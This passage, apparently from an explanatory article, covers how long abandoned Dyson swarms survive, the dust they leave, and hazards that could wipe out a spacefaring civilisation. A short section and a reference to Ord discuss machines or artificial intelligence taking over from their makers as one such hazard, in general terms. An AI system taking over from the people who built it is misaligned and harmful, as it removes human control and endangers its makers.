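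Extending the result to the whole Galaxy assumes that our neighbourhood is typical. The 2024 sample reaches only about 1,000 light years in a disc roughly 100,000 light years across. If some colonies stop expanding, as in Landis's model, we could live in an empty pocket of a Galaxy that is well settled elsewhere. The 2022 limits reach much further, but at those distances they are useful only for swarms that cover most of their star.

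The searches show that the nearby part of the Galaxy is not full of Dyson swarms. If one star in 100 had a warm swarm blocking at least a tenth of its light, the 2024 sample would have contained about 50,000 swarms. Even under the most pessimistic assumption in the table, astronomers would have recognised about 320. They found seven candidates, at least three of which are background galaxies. Along with the lack of visitors, this result gives some support to Hart's argument that a single expanding civilisation should have filled the Galaxy, provided that such a civilisation would enclose the stars it reached.

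The searches do not rule out tens of thousands of scattered swarms, the nearest perhaps only a few hundred light years away. Each swarm could belong to a different civilisation, or a single civilisation could have built them all. The searches also do not rule out past civilisations whose swarms have since disappeared, or societies that use a smaller share of their star's light. A civilisation that used 1% of the Sun's output would have about 200 billion times humanity's present power supply, but the 2024 search was not designed to find it.

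## How long a type II civilisation's structures last

Infrared searches can find only the swarms that exist now. If abandoned Dyson swarms stayed in orbit for a billion years, the nearly empty results would mean that few civilisations had ever built one near us, but we could infer almost nothing about the past from those results if swarms broke up within a century. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) calculated how long swarms would survive without upkeep and concluded that most would be short-lived by astronomical standards because their collectors would collide.

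### From the first collision to dust

A swarm's owners can steer its collectors out of one another's way. Suppose that the steering has failed and the collectors move through a thick shell on orbits tilted at every angle. In a time t, a collector of area A moving at speed v sweeps out a volume A × v × t. If N collectors share a shell of volume V, each has an average volume of V/N to itself, so a collector should hit another after about

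time to a collision = V / (N × A × v)

If the shell is as thick as its distance from the star, this simplifies to

time to a collision = time for one orbit / (2π × covered fraction)

At Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, a collector takes a year to complete one orbit. In a full swarm, which has a covered fraction of 1, it would last an average of 0.16 years, or 58 days, before hitting another collector. In that time it would travel as far as the Earth is from the Sun, and in a full swarm another collector blocks almost every path of that length.

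The collectors would collide at about 30 kilometres a second. Lacki assumed that they were about two and a half times as strong as today's satellites and would shatter if an impact delivered more than 100 kilojoules per kilogram of their mass. At that speed, a kilogram of debris carries about 450,000 kilojoules, enough to shatter a collector of more than four tonnes. Each collision therefore produces fragments that can destroy more collectors, and this collisional cascade grinds the swarm to dust. Engineers worry about the same process among satellites in Earth orbit.

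In Lacki's simulations, the first fragments are mostly too small to shatter a whole collector, but they blast out craters, and some of the chunks thrown out are large enough to shatter one. The full swarm would be gone in about 0.0063 years, a little over two days. It can break up long before the average collector would have had its first collision because, among billions of collectors, some collide almost at once. These times are rough because the simulations treat the swarm as uniform and ignore the energy that collisions use up.

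Both times are inversely proportional to the covered fraction:

| Swarm at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star | Average time before a collector hits another | Time for the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the whole star | 58 days | 2 days |
| Covers 10% | 1.6 years | 23 days |
| Covers 1% | 16 years | 8 months |
| 340 planet-sized screens | 1 million years | 41,000 years |

The last row describes a beacon made of 340 Earth-sized screens. At least one would pass in front of the star as seen from any direction, so distant astronomers could notice the star dimming. The screens cover only about one part in 6.5 million of the sky around the star, so a society that built nothing else would be far short of Type II. The cascade can't begin until two screens collide, which should take roughly 3,000 years.

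Stronger materials would slow a cascade but not prevent it. Lacki estimates that no material held together by chemical bonds could survive impacts much faster than 11 kilometres a second, because such impacts carry enough energy to strip electrons from carbon atoms.

Swarms around smaller stars would be destroyed sooner. Around a typical red dwarf, a swarm that received as much light as the Earth does would orbit in under five days, at 75 kilometres a second. If it covered the whole star, a collector would last about 18 hours on average, and the cascade would take about ten minutes. If astronomers found a warm, dense swarm around a red dwarf, someone or something would probably still be maintaining it.

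### Why orderly orbits only delay the end

Builders who wanted their swarm to last would put each belt of collectors at its own distance from the star rather than scatter the orbits at random. Two circular orbits of the same size around the same star must cross, just as any two equators drawn on one globe must. Lacki suggests changing the tilt gradually from one belt to the next, so that neighbouring collectors move almost in parallel and any collisions are gentle. If there are too many belts to fit without crossing, the collectors need constant control to pass through the gaps between one another.

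Planet-sized collectors that share a belt would start colliding within tens of thousands of years, even if their speeds differed by no more than a walking pace. Collisions this slow do no damage, but each one slightly changes two orbits. The belts widen until they overlap, and collectors from different belts then collide at higher speeds. Lacki estimates that the whole swarm could become disordered within perhaps tens of collision times. Wide gaps between belts would slow the process. Hooks that made collectors stick together would also slow it, but the clumped collectors would block less light.

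Planets disturb the orbits even if the collectors never touch. The most dangerous mechanism is the Lidov–Kozai effect, which Mikhail Lidov and Yoshihide Kozai described in 1962. Over thousands of orbits, a planet such as Jupiter pulls on a collector as if the planet's mass were spread in a ring around its whole orbit. The pull slowly changes the shape and tilt of the collector's orbit but leaves one quantity the same:

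√(1 − e²) × cos i

Here e is the eccentricity of the collector's orbit, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse, and i is the tilt of that orbit relative to the planet's. If the tilt decreases, cos i increases, so the orbit must become more stretched to compensate.

Circular orbits tilted less than 39° from the planet's orbital plane stay circular. Steeper orbits repeatedly stretch as their tilt falls, then become circular and steep again. A circular orbit that starts with a tilt of 60° reaches an eccentricity of about 0.77 by the time its tilt has fallen to 39°. A collector that began at Earth's distance from the star would then swing between about a quarter of that distance and nearly twice it, crossing most of the swarm at high speed. With a planet like Jupiter at Jupiter's distance from the star, a full cycle takes about 150,000 years, and Lacki expects a swarm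 at Earth's distance to be gone within a few hundred thousand years.

Other companions would take very different lengths of time to disrupt a swarm. Saturn alone would take about 3 million years. Alpha Centauri A, the nearest Sun-like star, has a companion star that would disrupt a swarm orbiting it at Earth's distance from the Sun in about 9,000 years. Among the double stars in one catalogue, the median time was 2.9 million years.

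Builders could avoid the Lidov–Kozai effect by keeping every orbit within 39° of the planets' plane. This would leave the star's poles uncovered, but the structures could still intercept up to 63% of its light, the share of a sphere that lies within 39° of its equator. However, planets with slightly elliptical orbits also disturb orbits near their plane. At Earth's distance, collisions start to do damage once the structures' orbital eccentricities reach about 0.011. Earth's eccentricity varies by about 0.06 because of the pull of the other planets, and Lacki thinks such variations would be enough to start a cascade of collisions.

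A heavy swarm's own gravity would also disturb its orbits. If the collectors weighed as much per square metre as a layer of water one metre deep, a full swarm at Earth's distance would have 47 times the mass of the Earth, and its gravity would upset the orbits within about 7,000 years. Lighter collectors avoid this problem, but starlight pushes them around more easily. The push depends on a collector's weight, shape and reflectivity, so collectors that differ in these ways gradually drift apart even if they start on the same orbit. Uneven heating adds to the drift. The side of a spinning collector that has just faced the star is warmer than the side about to face it, so it radiates more heat, which pushes the collector slightly along its orbit. Lacki estimates that this push, known as the Yarkovsky effect, would take at least 1.5 million years to disrupt the orbits of thin metal plates at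 Earth's distance, and less if the plates conducted heat poorly.

### Ways to make a swarm last

Greater distance from the star helps sparse swarms much more than dense ones. Even at 100 times Earth's distance, where an orbit takes 1,000 years, a collector in a full swarm on random orbits would last only about 160 years. A sparse set of planet-sized screens at 10 times Earth's distance would last more than 100 million years, and one beyond 40 times that distance could last about as long as the Solar System.

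Dense swarms need orderly, undisturbed orbits. The best place for one is around a star without planets or a companion, and red dwarfs are more likely than larger stars to be single. If there is a giant planet, the swarm should be far inside or far outside its orbit. General relativity predicts that elongated orbits slowly rotate, which would suppress the Lidov–Kozai effect inside Mercury's orbit, but starlight pushes harder there and collisions are more violent.

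Lacki suggests that astronomers might therefore have more success looking for swarms much hotter or much colder than a habitable planet. A full swarm around a Sun-like star would be too cold for the 2024 search to detect if it were more than about 15 times as far from its star as Earth is from the Sun, so that search would have missed some of the swarms most likely to outlast their builders.

A Type II civilisation could also remove the planets. Taking the Earth apart would use a few days of the Sun's output, and throwing Jupiter out of the Solar System would use a few decades of it. Ejecting a companion star would take many thousands of years, and the star would keep disrupting the swarm during that time.

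Steering is probably easier, because a collector can use starlight to change its orbit by tilting or changing how much it reflects. For collectors at Earth's distance that are as heavy as a metre-deep layer of water of the same area, Lacki calculates that sunlight could change their speed by up to 0.14 kilometres a second every thousand years. Undoing an orbital eccentricity of 0.01 takes a change of about 0.3 kilometres a second, or roughly 2,100 years of steady pushing. Jupiter's disturbance develops over tens of thousands of years, so collectors that began correcting early could keep up. If they waited until their orbits were badly stretched, sunlight would be too weak to restore them. Collectors that passed close to each other could also link up with tethers and swing one another onto better paths without using propellant.

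Starlight is especially useful for holding a structure in place because propellant runs out. Wright estimated that a solid shell with the mass of Jupiter, held in place by throwing off its own material, would last only about 200 years if a Jupiter-sized planet were as close to it as the Earth is to the Sun. He thought active control could hold the shell in place for cosmic lengths of time if the builders had used up all the planets to make it.

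Keeping the control system working for millions of years is harder. According to *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), which considers computing swarms around black holes, a long-lived swarm would also have to renew surfaces that wear away. Lacki imagines machines that copy themselves, collect wreckage and build new collectors from it. Some material would still be lost, because starlight blows the finest dust out of the system. The machines might also evolve to consume other material and stop maintaining the swarm. If the machines worked reliably, the swarm could outlast the society that built it indefinitely.

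### Clouds that hover

The mirrors in a swarm could hover instead of orbiting, because light pushes outwards on a thin enough mirror as strongly as gravity pulls it in. McInnes (2026) gives the required mass around the Sun as about 1.5 grams per square metre in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*. Enough of this material to surround the Sun at Earth's distance would have less than half the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Hovering mirrors could avoid most of the high-speed collisions that destroy orbiting swarms.

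A single hovering mirror does not stay in place. Sunlight and gravity both weaken with the square of the distance from the Sun, so if they balance at one distance they balance at every distance, and even a slight push sets the mirror drifting. Lacki estimates that the Sun's slow brightening alone would clear the Solar System of hovering mirrors within about 100,000 years.

McInnes found that a dense cloud of mirrors can hold itself together. The inner mirrors shade the outer ones, so light weakens with distance faster than gravity does:

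outward push / inward pull = β × exp(−τ)

β is the ratio of light pressure to gravity on an unshaded mirror, and τ measures the shading between the mirror and the star. The two forces balance where β = exp(τ). If a mirror drifts outwards, the shading increases and gravity pulls it back. If it drifts inwards, the extra light pushes it out again. A brighter star would move the balance point outwards but not remove it.

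Mirrors farther out must be lighter. Where the inner mirrors block 63% of the light, a mirror can weigh only about 0.6 grams per square metre. McInnes notes that aluminium film is still reflective when it is 15 nanometres thick and weighs about 0.04 grams per square metre. By the same formula, bare film of that weight could hover even where the cloud blocked about 97% of the light, so in principle such a cloud could capture nearly all of a star's output.

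These results hold for small disturbances of an idealised, uniform cloud. Light scattered among the mirrors can destabilise the outer edge, although the cloud's own gravity counteracts this. Comets would still hit the mirrors, and passing stars would disturb them. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, calls the idea elegant but warns that the balance might fail if the mirrors became less reflective or stopped facing the right way.

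His first concern is serious for the inner part of the cloud. Reflecting light pushes a mirror twice as hard as absorbing it, so a mirror that turned completely black would lose half its push. Any mirror with β below 2, meaning any mirror inside the point where the cloud blocks half the light, would then have no balance point and would fall towards the star. McInnes proposes making the collectors black from the start, so that they have no reflectivity to lose. They would have to weigh half as much as mirrors, about 0.8 grams per square metre where nothing shades them, which Wright compares to the thinnest gold leaf. Black collectors would also suit a civilisation that wanted the energy, but a collector that began to tumble would still catch less light and sink.

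McInnes's clouds are the best reason to doubt that every abandoned swarm breaks up quickly, but nobody has yet simulated such a cloud with ageing, imperfect collectors over millions of years.

### What remains after a cascade

A broken swarm might briefly be easier to see, because grinding exposes material that was hidden inside the collectors. If collectors a metre thick became grains a micron across, their light-blocking area could grow by a factor of several hundred thousand, and the dust from even a partial swarm could hide its star. The dust would soon clear around a star like the Sun, where light pressure blows away grains smaller than about a micron within roughly one orbit. Red dwarfs are too faint for this, so the grains there keep colliding until they become a thin gas of charged atoms, which might eventually settle into a disc and form new solid bodies.

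The dust that escapes could last much longer than the swarm. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* that tough grains about 0.3 microns in radius could survive between the stars for 100 million to 1 billion years and travel thousands of light years. To test the zoo hypothesis, Crawford proposed looking for escaped dust on the Moon, which has been collecting dust for about 4 billion years. The Sun's light and magnetic field would keep most of the grains away, but a few could reach the Moon slowly enough to survive the impact at least partly intact.

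Pinault and colleagues calculate that finding no artificial grains in a cubic metre of lunar soil would rule out Sun-like stars typically having released more than about 0.1 Earth masses of long-lived artificial dust each over the Galaxy's history. Whether this test could detect the remains of Dyson swarms depends on how massive the swarms were. Dyson's version had the mass of Jupiter, more than 3,000 times the limit. If all of that mass became durable dust, the test could detect such swarms even if only one Sun-like star in 3,000 had ever had one. But the swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg proposed, made from half of Mercury, would contain only about 0.03 Earth masses, so every Sun-like star could have had three of them without the test detecting any.

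### How many abandoned swarms we should see

If civilisations abandon swarms at a steady rate, the number of abandoned swarms still visible is that rate multiplied by how long each one lasts. One year is a generous lifetime for a dense swarm whose orbits cross. About 300,000 years is reasonable for an orderly swarm at Earth's distance from its star with a Jupiter nearby, and 100 million years would need an unusually stable design or location.

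| Swarms abandoned in the Galaxy over 10 billion years | Visible now if each lasts 1 year | If each lasts 300,000 years | If each lasts 100 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion (one for every star) | 10 | 3 million | 1 billion |
| 1 billion | 0.1 | 30,000 | 10 million |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 30 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.3 | 100 |

On the strictest reading of the 2024 search, the Galaxy now has at most about 60,000 warm swarms. If abandoned swarms last 300,000 years, civilisations could have built and lost up to 2 billion of them, one for every 50 stars. If they last 100 million years, the limit is 6 million, or one for every 17,000 stars. If they last only a year, the limit is 600 trillion, thousands of times the number of stars, so the search doesn't usefully limit how many there have been. Sparse screens also disappear too soon to accumulate. Lacki calculates that if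 every Sun-like star had once had the minimum set of 340, only about one in 20,000 would still have it.

The steady rate is an assumption, and a single burst of building would leave even less. Lacki asks whether a civilisation could have spread through the whole Milky Way a billion years ago and vanished without a trace. If it had enclosed the stars in warm swarms and then stopped maintaining them, the swarms would have disappeared in less than 1% of that time. The stars might never all have been enclosed at once, because swarms can fail in less time than it takes to settle a galaxy. The visible part could have been only a thin front of new swarms moving outwards, with ruined ones behind it.

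Besides dust, such a civilisation might have left behind systems without planets. Lacki suggests that it might destroy planets wherever it went to protect its swarms, and worries that life would then have nowhere to start again. The Solar System still has its planets, and astronomers have found thousands around other stars, so nobody has cleared all the systems near us. A civilisation that built lighter swarms, or left the planets alone, could have passed through without leaving this sign.

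Unless swarms are unusually stable or repair themselves, a Type II civilisation's waste heat would be visible for only slightly longer than the civilisation maintained its swarm. If it maintained the swarm for 10 million years, the 300,000 years after maintenance stopped would add only 3% to the time its heat was visible.

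## What could wipe out a whole spacefaring civilisation

Most unmaintained swarms soon grind themselves to dust, so a Type II civilisation that died would usually vanish from view as well. In *The Physics of Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, the physicist Michio Kaku wrote that a nearby supernova is perhaps the only serious threat to a Type II civilisation, although he is often credited with the popular claim that nothing known to science could kill one. He reserved the words "truly immortal" for Type III, which draws on the power of a whole galaxy. Kaku (2005), in *A heavenly home or oblivion?*, called Type II "nearly immortal" and named the death of its sun as the only possible threat. He mostly considered natural disasters and said little about what such a civilisation might do to itself.

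In the first paper of the Ĝ waste-heat search, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argue that a civilisation keeps expanding even if individual settlements die, as long as its settlements typically establish successful new ones faster than they die.

### Births and deaths of settlements

Suppose each settlement founds new ones at an average rate b and dies at an average rate d, independently of the others. Starting from one settlement, the next event is a death with probability d/(b + d) and a founding with probability b/(b + d). After a founding there are two settlements, and the descendants of both must die out for the civilisation to end. If q is the chance that everything descended from one settlement eventually dies out, then

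q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d)

When b is greater than d, this gives q = d/b. For n settlements, all n lines must fail, so

chance of dying out = (d/b)ⁿ

| Foundings per death | 1 settlement | 10 settlements | 100 settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 99% | 91% | 37% |
| 1.1 | 91% | 39% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | practically zero |

Wright and colleagues assume, as a deliberately slow case, that each settlement launches one ship every 10,000 years. If settlements last 100,000 years and every ship succeeds, there are ten foundings per death, and a civilisation with ten settlements has almost no chance of dying out. If only one ship in ten succeeds, the founding rate b equals the death rate d and the civilisation is certain to die out eventually, though this could take around 100 billion years for a million settlements. The formula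 shows what a civilisation's safety depends on, but nobody knows the success rate of starships, so it can't establish that any civilisation is safe.

The deaths of colonies can help a civilisation spread. In Landis's model, colonies that do not expand can surround those that would. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) adds colony death to that model and finds that when a colony on the frontier dies, the colonies it hemmed in can expand again, although the whole civilisation may also die before it fills the Galaxy.

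Decline is much faster if settlements stop founding new ones altogether. Kashyap, Mondal and colleagues (2015), in *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time*, show that the last of n independent settlements dies, on average, after

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / d

This sum grows very slowly, from 1.5 for two settlements to 5.2 for a hundred and about 26 for 100 billion. If every star in the Galaxy had a settlement, each lasted 100,000 years on average and nobody replaced any that died out, the Galaxy would be empty after about 2.6 million years.

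### Reach and speed

The settlement formula assumes that settlements die independently. Now add a common-cause hazard, a danger that can destroy many settlements at once, and suppose it strikes everywhere with probability c per year. Then, however many settlements there are,

expected survival ≤ 1/c

If a hazard that destroys every settlement strikes once every 10 million years on average, even a civilisation with a billion settlements can't expect to last longer than that. Wiping out an established civilisation takes either a hazard like this or a long period in which settlements die out faster than new ones are founded.

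To wipe out the whole civilisation, a hazard that starts in one place must also spread faster than the settlers. If the settlers spread at speed u and the hazard follows T years later at a higher speed v, it catches them u × T/(v − u) years after it sets out. A hazard moving at a tenth of light speed that set out a million years after settlers moving at a hundredth of light speed would catch them in about 110,000 years.

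| Hazard | Reach | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing of a Sun-like star | One planetary system | About 10 billion years | Calculated |
| Supernova | About 26 light years | Once per 700 million years at a given place | Calculated |
| Gamma-ray burst | Thousands of light years | Once per 100 million to 1 billion years at a given place | Calculated, very roughly |
| War | Probably nearby stars | Unknown | Guess |
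| Self-replicating weapons | The Galaxy | 1 million years to cross it at a tenth of light speed | Crossing calculated, likelihood guessed |
| Shared failure | Every settlement with the same flaw | Unknown | Guess |
| Machine takeover | Wherever machines or their signals go | 100,000 to 1 million years to cross the Galaxy | Crossing calculated, likelihood guessed |
| Spontaneous vacuum decay | Everything up to the cosmic horizon | More than 10^65 years | Calculated, if current physics holds |
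| Triggered vacuum decay | Everything up to the cosmic horizon | Unknown | Guess |

### Dying and exploding stars

A civilisation around a star like the Sun has about 5 billion years left before the star swells and then fades. At 30 kilometres a second, roughly the speed of present probes, a ship covers 10 light years in 100,000 years, a fifty-thousandth of the time available. Kaku's idea of reigniting the star is speculation, but moving to another star requires only accepting a long journey and building ships that keep working throughout it. A civilisation that stayed would no longer be Type II once its star dimmed.

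Supernovae come with less warning. Neil Gehrels and colleagues estimated in 2003 that a supernova within about 26 light years would destroy enough ozone to roughly double the harmful ultraviolet light at Earth's surface, and that one explodes that close about three times in 2 billion years. The damage would come from the loss of ozone, since at that distance even a supernova ten billion times as bright as the Sun would give Earth less than half a per cent as much light as the Sun does. People in sealed habitats don't depend on an ozone layer, and they already need tonnes of shielding per square metre against ordinary cosmic rays.

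An advanced society might also protect its planets. Centauri Dreams' *‘Shielding Swarms’ & SETI Observables* (2016) describes a proposal to put a swarm of ice particles between a planetary system and a star about to explode. Astronomers might notice such a project if small bodies near a dying star kept breaking up without colliding.

Gamma-ray bursts, brief beams of radiation from collapsing or merging stars, are dangerous from much further away. In 2005, Brian Thomas and colleagues modelled a burst that delivered 100 kilojoules per square metre to Earth, as one about 6,500 light years away might. In their model, it destroyed 35% of Earth's ozone on average. Sunlight delivers the same energy to a collector at Earth's distance in 73 seconds. Such a burst could devastate a biosphere but would do little to people behind thick walls.

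These explosions matter more before a civilisation exists. Centauri Dreams' *Risk Mitigation for Advanced Civilizations* (2016) notes that intelligence may need billions of years to evolve, and a single close explosion could cut that short. But a society like ours that grew by 1% a year, the rate Dyson assumed, would reach Type II in about 3,000 years, and the chance of a supernova within 26 light years in that time is about one in 200,000.

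Some astronomers have proposed that gamma-ray bursts kept the whole young Galaxy lifeless, and that civilisations are only now appearing because bursts have become rarer. This would explain why civilisations started late, but not how one that had already spread could disappear. Forgan (2019) objects in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* that no known astrophysical hazard covers the whole Galaxy. Even radiation from an active black hole at the Galaxy's centre reaches only about 10,000 light years. A circle of that radius covers 4% of the Galaxy's disc, although stars are more densely packed there.

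Settlers could also return. If a burst killed everyone in each region every 500 million years, and neighbours took a million years to resettle it, bursts would leave only 0.2% of the Galaxy empty at any time. Kaku's claim that a Type II civilisation is nearly immortal therefore holds up well against natural disasters, provided that the civilisation lives in shielded habitats and eventually leaves its star.

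### War between settlements

War could still wipe out a civilisation that has settled a nearby star, although Wright and colleagues think settling one removes the danger of extinction through interplanetary war. In one second, a Type II civilisation collects enough energy to accelerate nearly 900 million one-tonne projectiles to a tenth of light speed, ignoring losses. Each would hit with the energy of about 100 megatons of TNT. An attacker might need fewer against a dense swarm, because disabling the collectors' steering would let them destroy one another. Habitats scattered through the outer planetary system would be harder to find and destroy.

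Distance protects a widely spread civilisation from being wiped out by war. An attacker looking at a settlement 10,000 light years away sees it as it was 10,000 years ago, and a projectile at a tenth of light speed takes another 100,000 years to arrive. By then the target may have founded settlements the attacker has never seen. A war could plausibly destroy everyone around one star or several neighbouring ones, but to destroy a civilisation spread over thousands of light years, the attackers would have to pursue its settlers as they expanded. No one can calculate how often either would happen.

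### Weapons that copy themselves

Self-replicating weapons, known as "berserkers" after Fred Saberhagen's science-fiction stories about machines built to destroy all life, could follow a civilisation's frontier as it expands. Wright and colleagues give two reasons why berserkers don't explain an empty Galaxy. Settlements on the far side of the Galaxy would have up to millions of years to improve their defences before the machines arrived. If the machines improved as quickly and won, they would themselves be an intelligent civilisation spanning the Galaxy.

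The second reason is better, since nobody knows whether defence gets easier as technology advances. But it assumes that we would notice the victorious machines, and we might miss weapons lying dormant among asteroids. The machines would also have had to leave life on Earth alone. In 1983 the astrophysicist David Brin considered machines that attack only when they detect technology, which would explain our survival so far. But machines already in the Solar System would have picked up our radio broadcasts within hours, so the nearest ones would have to be many light years away.

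Forgan tested a related idea, that copying errors turn some exploration probes into predators that eat the rest. He placed predators and prey on a network of 500 stars, with probes travelling between neighbours. The core of the model is an equation from ecology. If R is the number of prey probes at a star and P the number of predators, then

growth of predators = P × (g × R − m)

where g measures how well they multiply by hunting and m is the rate at which they fail. When R falls below m/g, predators fail faster than they multiply, and the prey recover. In one of Forgan's examples, a star that could support 20,000 prey ends up with about 1,000. The numbers first rise and fall over cycles of roughly 9 million years, then settle down. He concluded that predators don't reduce the number of probes enough to explain why we see none. The prey survive because the predators depend on them.

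Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, removed that dependence. A mutated probe would presumably still be able to mine asteroids, which adds a term a to the equation:

growth of predators = P × (g × R − m + a)

If a is greater than m, predators in this model multiply even when there are no prey left, so they drive the original probes to extinction and then spread about as fast as the originals would have. A self-replicating weapon could therefore destroy every settlement, but the same ability to live off asteroids would leave the Galaxy full of weapons.

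For the Galaxy to end up empty, the machines would have to kill everyone and then stop. Stopping early would spare settlements that could spread again, and a single machine that failed to stop could refill the Galaxy with copies. Chen and colleagues suggest that numbers could also stay low if the mutation left predators able to feed only on the original probes. In that case, though, Forgan's result applies again and the prey survive.

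### Failures that settlements share

Settlements that are far apart can also be alike. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours, because they all ran the same software. Settlements that descend from one design could likewise inherit one hidden defect, for example in the machinery that builds starships. Even if the defect killed no one, it would end the civilisation by stopping new foundings, after which the last settlements would die within some tens of settlement lifetimes.

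Using several different designs is a strong protection. If, for illustration, every design had a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, a civilisation that used only one would have a 10% chance of extinction from this cause, and one that used five unrelated designs would have a 1 in 100,000 chance. The danger should be greatest early on, when most settlements still use what their founders brought, and should shrink as they change their technology.

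The speed of light limits how far a cultural collapse could spread. Wright and colleagues argue that worlds many light years apart can't share an economy or a government, so each would develop its own culture and a collapse on one would not bring down the rest. They therefore reject models in which a civilisation spread over many stars outgrows its resources and fails all at once. Their argument would fail if anyone could travel or communicate faster than light. It also applies only to failures that need constant contact. A dangerous message or a destructive program needs to arrive only once and could cross the Galaxy in 100,000 years, though each settlement would have to receive it and act on it.

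Distance gives much less protection to settlements around one star. Light crosses a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun in about 17 minutes, so billions of habitats could share software, money and rulers, and panics could spread among them. A Type II civilisation that never left its star could therefore have a billion settlements and be about as vulnerable as one with only a handful.

### Machines that replace their makers

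A machine takeover could reach every settlement, because machines can travel wherever settlers can and may already be running the settlements. It could wipe out the people who built a civilisation, but it would explain the silence only if it also removed the visible signs of what they built. Machines that kept a Dyson swarm running would give off as much waste heat as its builders did.

Kipping's limit on expansion between galaxies applies to such machines too, because his model covers any self-spreading change. If one civilisation has arisen per galaxy and machines replaced all of them, fewer than about one in a million of the machine successors can have spread between galaxies at a tenth of light speed.

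Anyone who attributes the silence to machine takeovers therefore has to explain why machines capable of defeating a whole civilisation almost never expand. They might have goals that need only one planet, or they might break down without their makers. Both explanations are guesses, and both are less plausible for a society with settlements at many stars than for one on a single planet, because the machines could already travel between stars and copy themselves.

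### Decay of the vacuum

Vacuum decay would reach further than any weapon. The Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, has the same strength throughout space, but that strength may not be the one with the lowest energy. If so, the vacuum is metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill. Quantum tunnelling could then take the field to a lower energy at one point, creating a bubble with different physics. The bubble would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

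Whether the vacuum is metastable depends largely on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) puts the upper limit on this mass for complete stability at 171.53 ± 0.42 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). The standard average of the measured mass lies within about one standard deviation of the limit, and one other determination lies 2.6 standard deviations above it. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) uses a mass of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV and also concludes that stability remains possible. Both results assume that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, holds at energies far beyond those reached in any experiment.

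If the vacuum is metastable, the decay rate is proportional to exp(−S), where

S = 8π² / (3|λ|)

and λ measures how strongly the Higgs field acts on itself at very high energies. Small changes in λ have enormous effects. If its size is 0.013, the exponential is about 10^−879, and at 0.014 it is about 10^−816.

Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, calculated a rate of about 10^−871 vacuum decays per billion years in a cube 3.3 billion light years on each side. Uncertainty about the top quark and the strong nuclear force moves the exponent by hundreds. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017), in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, had put the lifetime of the universe at 10^161 years, and at more than 10^65 years with 95% confidence. These estimates differ hugely, but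 under any of them spontaneous vacuum decay has almost certainly never destroyed a civilisation.

Cosmic expansion limits even this hazard. Distant galaxies are moving apart so fast that a bubble starting in one could never reach some others. Kashyap and colleagues calculate that two settlements at least 5 million light years apart, far enough to escape the gravity of our local group of galaxies, would eventually face independent risks. By the sum for independent settlements, the second could then raise expected survival by at most half. The gain would be about 20% if the vacuum lasted 170 billion years on average, and close to half if it lasted 1.7 trillion. If the vacuum lasts longer than the stars, as the Standard Model implies, they suggest planning for the death of the stars first.

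A civilisation might also cause vacuum decay. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 20 physicists, most of whom had published on the subject. On average they gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum is metastable and, if it is, an 18.8% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger its decay. Answers to the second question were split, with 11 of the 20 giving 0% and five giving 90% or more.

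Some who answered 0% argued that the hot early universe would already have triggered any possible decay. The five replied, in effect, that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything physics allows, perhaps with an accelerator as wide as a star or with artificial black holes. Stone and colleagues wrote to 105 researchers, and some declined because they feared headlines about the danger of present experiments, so the sample may be biased. The survey measures opinion, and nobody has calculated how to trigger a decay.

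We couldn't see a distant civilisation vanish through vacuum decay, because the bubble would reach us almost together with the last light from where it began, and destroy us. Vacuum decay could explain the silence only through a selection effect. If civilisations usually triggered it soon after becoming visible, any astronomers who saw one would die soon afterwards, and most living astronomers would see no other civilisations.

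If bubbles often reached any given place, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before many bubbles had arrived. But Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2005, with 99.9% confidence, that disasters of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years. A bubble behaves like an expansion at close to light speed in Kipping's model, and one such launch per billion galaxies fills half the universe. Together, these results imply that at most a few civilisations per billion galaxies can have triggered a decay, so decay can't be the usual end of civilisations unless civilisations are extraordinarily rare.

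### Does spreading out bring safety?

The popular case for settling space is that having more homes makes us safer. In an interview for National Geographic's *There's Only One Way for Humanity to Survive. Go to Mars* (2018), Kaku defended a line from one of his books, "Either we must leave the Earth or we will perish." The philosopher Toby Ord makes a narrower case in *The Precipice* (2020), arguing that settling other planets removes the risks that strike each planet separately, such as asteroids. He expects planets to partly share the risks of war and disease, and to share almost completely the risks of an artificial intelligence takeover or vacuum decay. The distinction between d and c is the same.

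Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion would create new dangers. For instance, technology that can steer an asteroid away from a planet can also steer one towards it, and rival worlds would have reasons to use it as a weapon. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers of different worlds would evolve into different species, live too far apart to share a government, and fear one another too much to stay at peace.

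Deudney's argument is strongest for the first centuries in the Solar System, when every settlement is within range of every other. Torres argues that the danger extends to other stars, while Wright and colleagues see distance as protection. Both can be right, since distance makes war harder to prevent and harder to finish. Torres gives good reason to expect many settlements to die, but little reason to expect all of them to.

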